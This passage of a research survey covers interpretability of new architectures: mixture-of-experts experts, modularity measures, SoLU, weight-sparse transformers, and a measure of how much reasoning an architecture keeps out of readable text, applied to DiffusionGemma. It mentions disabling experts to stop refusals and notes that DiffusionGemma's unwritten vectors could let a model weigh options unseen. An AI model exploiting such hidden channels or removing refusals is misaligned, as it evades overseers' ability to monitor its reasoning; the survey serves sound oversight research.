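Tracing information from one token to another may be a more lasting problem. The newer experiments replace a layer's whole state, which shows that the state matters but not which earlier tokens supplied the relevant part. Barez and colleagues still list three open questions: how such states store information, whether they use superposition, and how to trace causes through successive updates. An observer can record the state at every token, so better tools could still solve this problem.

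Even a temporary delay matters if developers deploy a model before anyone can analyse it, and frequent changes of architecture would keep interpretability tools behind the models in use. Automated search could make this worse, since ASI-Arch alone produced more than 100 successful variants of linear attention. Developers can shorten the delay for steering, probes and tuned lenses by keeping the residual stream when they replace attention, but this doesn't shorten it for circuit analysis.

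## Mixture-of-experts models: whether built-in modules are interpretable

A mixture-of-experts model divides the MLP in each transformer layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers adopted this design because it saves money, but it would also make their models easier to interpret if each expert had a job that a person could name.

### How a router chooses experts

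The router multiplies a token's activations x by a matrix to get one score for each expert, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and keeps the k largest:

y = sum of gᵢ Eᵢ(x) over the k selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Suppose a layer has four experts with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The layer's output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's, and the other two experts do not run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token. OLMoE, an open research model, has 64 and uses eight.

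Extra experts let a model store more, but the model runs only the ones selected for each token. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them per token. A company that competes on price can therefore offer much of a large model's performance at close to a small model's running cost, provided it has enough memory for all the experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call mixture-of-experts the dominant way to scale language models in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

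Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty to discourage uneven use, and this also spreads the work across the chips that hold the experts. The penalty does not depend on whether the tokens sent to an expert have anything in common.

### What experts respond to

Early results gave little sign of the division by subject one might expect, with one expert for medicine, another for computer code and so on. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) describes a network with five experts for the ten handwritten digits. Each expert could have handled two digits, but the router used only three of the experts. In a second network, trained on both digits and pictures of clothing, one expert handled a mixture of the two. The developers of Mixtral, an open language model, found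 no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it.

Herbst and colleagues looked at the neurons inside experts. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of code, they trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons. A probe restricted to one neuron succeeds only if some neuron tracks the concept closely. Across 12 models, one-neuron probes did better on experts than on ordinary MLPs, and the advantage was largest in models that use a small share of their experts per token. Probes also did better on OLMoE than on OLMo-7B, an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

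This comparison favours the experts because Herbst and colleagues report the best result anywhere in the model. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so they could choose from 1,024 experts, whereas an ordinary model has only one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. With 5,000 examples per concept, an average OLMoE expert would receive 625, and about 156 of those would be left for the final test. With samples that small, the best of 1,024 scores could be high partly by luck.

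They then labelled whole experts. One language model read the 20 passages in which an expert changed the residual stream most, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. Another used the description to distinguish ten passages that activated the expert from ten that did not. For most experts, the F1 score was above 0.8. The labels included closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), the endings of chemical names, and the administrative districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

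Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde reached a less hopeful conclusion in *RouterInterp* (2026). For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predict when the router will select it. They had a language model describe the features, then grouped the descriptions into about 50 topics. The features of an expert with a single job should all fall under one topic, while 20 features picked at random would cover about 16.6. On average, an expert's features covered 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One topic is a strict standard, since a field like medicine could span several of the 50. But some experts combined subjects that no sensible grouping would put together, such as "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

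Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method that Herbst and colleagues had used. Its average F1 score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The new test was harder, with 15 passages that activated the expert and 85 that did not. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on an even split but 0.26 on this one. The original test also drew its passages from the expert's strongest activity, so a label could pass by describing only that activity. Zimmermann and colleagues' tests of image units had the same weakness. Longer descriptions, based on up to 45 features per expert, raised the scores to 0.49 and 0.60, respectively.

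The two studies can both be partly right, because an expert whose neurons each have one meaning can still serve many unrelated topics. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 8,192 experts, based on the ten words each promotes most. About 15% were clear specialists in one category, and 12% mainly absorbed very common tokens.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why training produces mixed experts. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, as features can share a neuron in superposition. The load-balancing penalty may also contribute, because when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, it pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. If so, a rule that developers adopted for efficiency makes experts harder to label. Lasy and colleagues argue for this explanation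 but do not report testing it by training otherwise identical models with and without the penalty.

### Why routing complicates circuit analysis

Routing helps researchers because they can record which experts ran for a token and ignore the rest, which contributed nothing. But the experts that run change from token to token. OLMoE can choose eight of 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways in a single layer. gpt-oss-20b has 35,960 possible choices per layer and about 10¹⁰⁹ possible paths through its 24 layers. A circuit that researchers trace on one prompt may therefore run through different weights on the next, even if the model is doing the same task.

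Routing also makes the usual experiments harder to interpret. When researchers disable a component, they change the residual stream, and routers in later layers may then select different experts. A drop in performance could come from the missing component or from the new route. Researchers can force the model to keep its original route, but then they are studying a computation the model would not have performed on its own. Routing can also change abruptly. If the last selected expert scores 2.00 and the next one 1.99, a tiny change in the activations can replace one with the other. Methods that estimate effects from small changes can miss this switch.

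Knowing an expert's label helps only a little, because it describes when the expert runs, not what it computes. Herbst and colleagues tried to connect the two in OLMoE by writing sentences in which a labelled expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to that word, but only eight experts run for each token, so this shows little more than that the router selected it. On control sentences, the labelled experts were idle 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert picked at random. They still ran much more often on the test sentences than on the controls, which suggests that the labels help predict routing.

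Lasy and colleagues propose studying combinations or paths of experts, which may have clearer meanings than single experts. They also point to practical uses that don't require identifying a complete circuit. Other researchers have made models stop refusing unsafe requests by disabling a small set of experts. This shows that those experts contribute to refusals, but they may also do many other things.

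### Monet: a quarter of a million experts per layer

With only 64 experts, each one has to cover many topics. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, increased the number to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles experts from interchangeable halves. In one version, a layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any pair forms an expert:

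expert (i, j) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the first half, Vⱼ and cⱼ to the second, and σ is a nonlinear function. Doubling the number of halves doubles the memory but quadruples the number of experts. However, 512 experts share each half, so the experts are not fully independent. A second version divides the experts differently and performed better.

Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary LLaMA-style models of similar total size on 100 billion tokens each. At the largest size, about 4 billion parameters, the better version of Monet averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. With five worked examples in each prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. These drops of one or two percentage points were far smaller than those for models in the same study whose activations were passed through sparse autoencoders.

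The researchers counted an expert as a specialist if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for one subject as for any other. They then removed a subject's specialists and checked whether performance fell in other subjects. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, and lowered the average for five other programming languages by 1.1 points. OLMoE had no specialists by this definition. In another test, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic response to provocative prompts from 0.93 to 0.77 without lowering the benchmark average.

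These tests show that developers can find and remove some kinds of knowledge in Monet, but not that a typical expert is easy to understand. Park and colleagues present examples of clear experts, such as one for US states, but a model's own explanations of its experts were less convincing. For an expert that responds to the word "cartilage", the model generated a description of a thin protective membrane.

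### MoE-X: experts with few active neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, started with small models trained on records of chess games, because what a neuron might represent can be checked against the known position on the board. They found that neurons matched facts about the board better when the MLP was wider and, up to a point, when fewer neurons were active at once. A mixture-of-experts layer has both properties, since it is equivalent to one very wide MLP with most neurons switched off.

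Their design, MoE-X, makes two further changes. First, each expert uses an activation function (ReLU) that sets negative values to exactly zero. Second, the router sends tokens to the experts it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number:

expected active neurons = D × Φ(μ ÷ s)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and s are the estimated mean and spread of its neurons' inputs for this token, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. An expert with 2,048 neurons and a μ/s ratio of −1 would have about 325 active neurons. So unlike an ordinary router, this one selects experts partly for a property that should make them easier to interpret.

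The researchers compared designs that use the same number of parameters per token. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, and reconstruction measures how much of the board researchers can recover from the neurons together.

| Chess model | Validation loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, no experts | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
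| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage came from using experts. The further gain in reconstruction came mainly from ReLU, which alone raised the score to 0.829. ReLU made both scores slightly worse in the model without experts, so its benefit depends on the rest of the design.

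Monet did worse on the chess test than the ordinary GPT-2-style model. Yang and colleagues suspect Monet's routing method, which makes the experts' routing scores depend on one another and so keeps the experts from working independently. But the chess test scores neurons, while Park and colleagues removed whole groups of experts, so a design can do well on one test and badly on the other.

MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on ordinary text, but the small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token and the small GPT-2 uses 124 million, so Switch is a fairer comparison. The small MoE-X had higher perplexity than Switch on three of four datasets (19.4 compared with 18.4 on OpenWebText, for example), and the medium-sized models were about even. When a language model wrote and tested descriptions of 1,000 random neurons, the small MoE-X scored about as well as a GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder.

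Both designs therefore lose little performance at the sizes tested, which are far below those of leading models. The loss may grow with the number of experts. Lasy and colleagues accept that having very many experts can make routing clearer, but warn that getting this clarity can require more experts than is efficient for a given amount of training compute.

### Measuring modularity in a trained network

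Experts are modules that a designer drew in advance. A network without them might still divide into parts during training. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such divisions by treating a network as a graph in which the neurons are points and the absolute weights are the strengths of the links. An algorithm divides the neurons into groups, usually 12, and a score called n-cut measures how cleanly they separate:

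n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of links leaving the group ÷ total strength of links at the group's neurons)

Suppose two groups have total strengths of 10 and 20, and the links between them have a strength of 2. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/20 = 0.3. A lower score means a cleaner division. Because a few strong weights can create groups by chance, Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and checked whether the real network had a lower score than its shuffled copies. It generally did for six well-known ImageNet networks from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, but often did not for smaller convolutional networks.

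Training networks to have a low n-cut had mixed results. The researchers trained small digit classifiers with a penalty for high n-cut, and pruned some of them by setting most weights to zero. In the pruned networks, the average n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. In the unpruned networks, n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93 and accuracy held steady, but most were no more modular than their shuffled copies. Starting training with weights already arranged in groups didn't reduce accuracy, but it did little to make convolutional networks more modular.

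Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, describe brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive:

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of (length of connection × absolute weight)

During training, the method also swaps neurons' positions when this shortens the connections. In one task, two outputs depended on different pairs of inputs, and the trained network visibly split into two unconnected parts. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but on three tasks that involved learning formulas, the error rose to between 1.3 and 11 times its original value. These networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours.

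### Separate wiring and separate jobs

The modules in a network's wiring may not correspond to separate tasks. For example, a network might have to report a temperature of 20 and a pressure of 6. One group of neurons computes their sum, 26, and another computes their difference, 14. The output layer recovers the temperature as (26 + 14) ÷ 2 and the pressure as (26 − 14) ÷ 2. The structure is modular because the groups have no connections to each other. But neither group handles temperature or pressure alone, and removing either group makes both readings wrong.

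Liu and colleagues found something similar in a network trained to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. The network had three clearly separate modules and answered every question correctly, but removing any one module reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%. The researchers compare the modules to voters because all of them contribute to each answer, rather than each handling a separate share of the questions.

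Mixture-of-experts models have separate wiring by design, but the mixed topics in gpt-oss-20b show that separate wiring alone does not give each expert a separate function. Removing modules and checking which abilities suffer, as Park and colleagues did with programming languages, tests function more directly. This test is harder to build into an architecture search because it requires a list of abilities to check and a new round of testing for every module or group removed, while N-cut requires only the network's weights.

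## SoLU and weight-sparse transformers: language models designed to be interpretable

Developers adopted mixture-of-experts layers to save money, and any gain in interpretability was a by-product. Researchers at Anthropic in 2022 and at OpenAI in 2025 instead changed the transformer to make it easier to understand, and measured the downsides. Anthropic's design at first seemed to have almost none, while OpenAI's made models at least a hundred times more expensive to train and run.

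### Anthropic's softmax linear unit

Every MLP layer passes its neurons' values through an activation function. Transformers in 2022 usually used one called GeLU, which is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately, so a layer can spread a feature thinly over many neurons at no penalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons compete:

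SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax, which attention uses to weight tokens, here weights the layer's neurons and strongly favours the largest values. SoLU multiplies each value by its weight. Suppose a layer of four neurons could represent a feature on one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), or across all four, as (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have a length of 4, but SoLU treats them very differently:

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (3.8, 0, 0, 0)

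SoLU(2, 2, 2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

The first vector keeps about 95% of its length and the second keeps 25%. A feature with its own neuron therefore has more influence on later layers, which creates pressure during training for features to line up with neurons.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after SoLU, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size. With this change, models of up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

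To test interpretability, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages in which it activated strongly and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons in the ordinary models were judged interpretable, compared with about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

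### Features that the normalisation step let back in

Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own spread, so multiplying the whole vector by a constant beforehand makes no difference. The denominator of softmax is such a constant, which means that it cancels out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

The exponential still favours large values, but normalisation can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues had been interpreting the activations before normalisation, when such a feature is so small that an observer might overlook it, but the rest of the model receives them afterwards, when the feature can be large again.

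The researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if features were hidden in small activations. Someone who read only the SoLU activations could believe they understood the layer while missing much of what it computes.

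The interpretability test couldn't detect this because it used only the strongest activations. Zimmermann and colleagues' later tests of image units had the same weakness. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure and no longer think it is a good guide for choosing architectures.

The 30% to 50% penalty may therefore be a better estimate of how much discouraging superposition hurts performance than the near-zero penalty of the final design. It could also be too high, because part of it may come from SoLU making the models harder to train, which the researchers suspected when they first added normalisation. They consider the results circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when the model had less room for it and recovered when that room was restored.

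### Holding most weights at zero

OpenAI's design restricts the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They start with all the weights in use and reduce the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

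A typical model in the study has 2,048 residual stream channels, and at this level of sparsity a neuron can read from only a few of them. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up connections needed elsewhere, so training favors concentrating each concept in a few channels.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. They treated the model as a graph. Its nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights. For each task, an algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising

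task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets how strongly it favours small circuits. It freezes every other node at its average activation over the training data, so that the node can no longer carry information about the current prompt. The researchers usually accepted the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They also ran the reverse test, in which they froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

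One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in four steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer activates for either kind of mark. Another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's value as its key and the second neuron's value as its value.
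3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always the same positive number. It matches the key at the opening mark, so the head attends there and copies the kind of mark.
4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might be able to find this circuit by reading the weights, without any test prompts.

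A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability. This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt anyone could trace it without test prompts.

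On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on the training data. Unlike most comparisons between architectures, this one isn't confounded by a difference in overall performance, because the two models predict code equally well. But the comparison covers 20 simple tasks, and circuit size is only a proxy for how well someone can understand a model.

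### Whether the circuits belong to the full model

An algorithm that searches for small circuits may build one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using sparse models trained on simple English stories. Drori mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

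Drori then used the algorithm to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The algorithm found a circuit with only about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability above 95%. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two names in the prompts used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun just by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. That shortcut fails when both names are male or both are female. In those cases, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many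 of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched, so they can't be how the full model does the task.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Part of the problem may also come from Drori's change to the method, which set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori now suspects that averages would have given more faithful, larger ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The sixteenfold difference could remain under a stricter algorithm, since Gao and colleagues pruned sparse and dense models in the same way, but nobody has checked. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has stronger support than most because it predicted mistakes that the full model then made.

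Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

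| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. The dense model also has about 50 times as many nonzero weights to explain. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since most rules refer only to one or two neighbouring tokens. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

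### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability. No company competing on performance would choose this design, because on a fixed budget it would get a model no better than a dense one that used a hundredth of the computation or less.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and also improves predictions, because training has more freedom to choose which connections to keep. However, the wider model has many more zeros, and current hardware has to process most of them as if they were ordinary weights.

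Chips for AI are fast because they load and multiply solid blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose circuits, which can skip scattered zeros. In theory, skipping zeros saves time when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero (60 ÷ 989), but the researchers found that it did so only below 1%. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a chip that processes the full matrix does about 1,000 times as many multiplications as the result requires. That is similar to the top of the estimated range, so much of the extra computation may be multiplication by zero.

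Better software could recover some of this. The current training method starts with a dense model, computes updates for every weight, including those it will set to zero, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Drori's version of the training code already ran about three times as fast. But Gao and colleagues don't expect the gap to close. A chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each one to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic.

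Scale is a separate obstacle, as the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than even a small commercial model has. With the architecture unchanged, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, a small, direct example of better performance making a model harder to interpret.

### Getting sparse circuits from dense models

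Sparse models might still help explain dense ones, even if they can't compete with them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges" at every attention and MLP block. Each bridge translates activations between the models in both directions. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

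A researcher can then find an understandable channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change for the dense model. In one test, the researchers switched a channel that records the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single", and the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both examples were hand-picked and used a four-layer model. The researchers suggest using bridges to study only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, which would need less computation than explaining an entire model.

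Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the dense model's weights. They approximate each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. Researchers can switch off a unit and measure the effect, as they would with a neuron.

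Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small in this way, then trained the nonzero values further. They compared the result with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights but was trained to be sparse from the start.

| | Sparse factors from GPT-2 Small | Sparse training from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Text used | 20.6 million tokens | 2,884 million tokens |
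| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The factored model reached the same loss as the model trained to be sparse, using under 1% as much training text. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were about the same size. On two others, disabling the circuits found in the sparse-trained model barely hurt performance or even improved it, while disabling the factored model's circuits did hurt performance.

The count leaves out the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2. But a developer who has already trained a dense model for performance only has to run the additional step, so this result is good evidence that part of the reported increase in compute comes from the training method. It does not show that the step would take little compute at the sparsity OpenAI used. The replacement matrices have about a third as many nonzero weights as the originals, while only one in 1,000 weights is nonzero in OpenAI's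 sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix. They caution that individual units don't necessarily have a single meaning.

### Fewer active neurons instead of fewer weights

Other work of 2026 returned to activations, where SoLU began. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, gave a five-layer model very wide MLP layers and allowed only a few neurons per layer to be active for each token:

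MLP(x) = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × x))

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to exactly zero, so rescaling cannot restore them. SoLU only made small activations smaller, so normalisation could enlarge them again.

The researchers trained 35 models of different widths and values of K on simple children's stories. For each of 100 neurons in every model they tested, a language model described what activates the neuron, then used that description to tell passages that activate it from passages that don't.

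| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Chance is 0.5, so most of the improvement comes from limiting the number of active neurons, and a smaller part comes from the extra width. The researchers also trained a dense MLP to imitate one of the sparse layers and found that each dense neuron combined the roles of roughly 150 sparse ones. Circuits for single predictions had a median of only 12 neurons, but the researchers found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's warning applies here too.

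To estimate the cost, they fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models, where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

By this formula, a model's active neurons can be cut from 64 to 8 with no change in loss if its MLP layers are made about 2.3 times as wide. But the formula compares two sparse models. In the table, matching a dense model took eight times as many neurons, and the layer must compute all 8,192 values before selecting the top eight. This takes substantially more compute, although the increase is far below the hundredfold or more that Gao and colleagues reported for sparse weights. Nobody knows how either increase would change at the scale of a commercial model.

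A router can avoid most of that computation by choosing which neurons to run. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) reduced each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer to a single neuron and removed its nonlinear function. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than ordinary MLPs trained with the same amount of computation, so sparsity doesn't always reduce performance. Schug examined interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Similar words, such as characters' names, tended to activate similar sets of neurons, but Schug didn't test whether people could understand these neurons better than those of an ordinary model.

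## DiffusionGemma: measuring how much reasoning an architecture can hide

Observers can rely on a model's written reasoning only if its architecture forces long reasoning into the text, as the ordinary transformer does. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure of how much reasoning an architecture can keep out of the text. Developers can calculate it before training a model. Three months later, researchers at Google DeepMind used it to examine DiffusionGemma, an experimental language model that carries unwritten information from one step to the next.

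### Counting the steps between readable states

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a network as a circuit of simple operations joined by wires. Each operation combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that run side by side don't lengthen the path, so widening a layer adds little depth. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on. Counting layers would be a cruder measure, since someone would have to decide whether a normalisation step, for example, is a layer.

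Consider a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer needs one multiplication and one activation function, so its depth is 2.
- The second needs one multiplication, two rounds of addition and one activation function, so its depth is 4.
- The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition, so its depth is 3.

The total is 9. Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit for a real model, so researchers calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function, which gives an upper bound.

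They then mark the points in the circuit that people can interpret. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that doesn't pass through another one. In an ordinary language model, the marked points are the prompt and every token the model writes, so the count starts again at each token. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bound is

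4,370 + 8 × log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. This gives 4,450 for 1,024 tokens and 4,490 for 32,768 tokens, so a text 32 times as long adds only 40 steps. If nobody could read the tokens, the count would continue from one to the next, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning could be about 1,000 times as deep as one.

Other architectures allow longer hidden paths. Looped transformers, for instance, run the same layers several times before each token. With recurrent layers, which pass a state from token to token, the maximum path length grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model can store activation vectors in a memory that persists between conversations, the length of the text no longer limits the path length.

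Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released software that calculates the bound in seconds from a description of the architecture. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than careful hand calculations. Since the software doesn't need a trained model, a developer could easily limit opaque serial depth during an architecture search. But the result depends heavily on which points someone marks as interpretable, and there is no precise test for whether a point is interpretable. There is also a stricter measure, called NLS depth.

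### How DiffusionGemma writes

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 to make text generation faster. An ordinary (autoregressive) model writes one token at a time, from left to right. DiffusionGemma works on a block of 256 tokens, called a canvas:

1. Fill the canvas with random tokens.
2. Run the transformer over the whole canvas. Each position can attend to the prompt and to every other position, including later ones. The model outputs a probability for every possible token at every position.
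3. Draw a token for each position from these probabilities. Keep the tokens where the model is most certain, and replace the rest with new random ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions are confident and stop changing, or until the model has taken 48 steps. The average is about 12.
5. Add the finished canvas to the text, where it can no longer change, and start the next one.

The model also carries a list of numbers for each position from one step to the next. This self-conditioning vector is

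s = the sum of p(v) × e(v) over all tokens v

where p(v) is the probability the model has just given to token v, and e(v) is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 × e(cat) + 0.3 × e(dog). A small MLP transforms the vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas. Timothy Gao, in *DiffusionGemma Explained* (2026), suggests that this helps the model distinguish its own guesses from the random tokens, which look the same on the canvas. The vectors never appear in the finished text, so the model could use them to weigh several options without anyone noticing.

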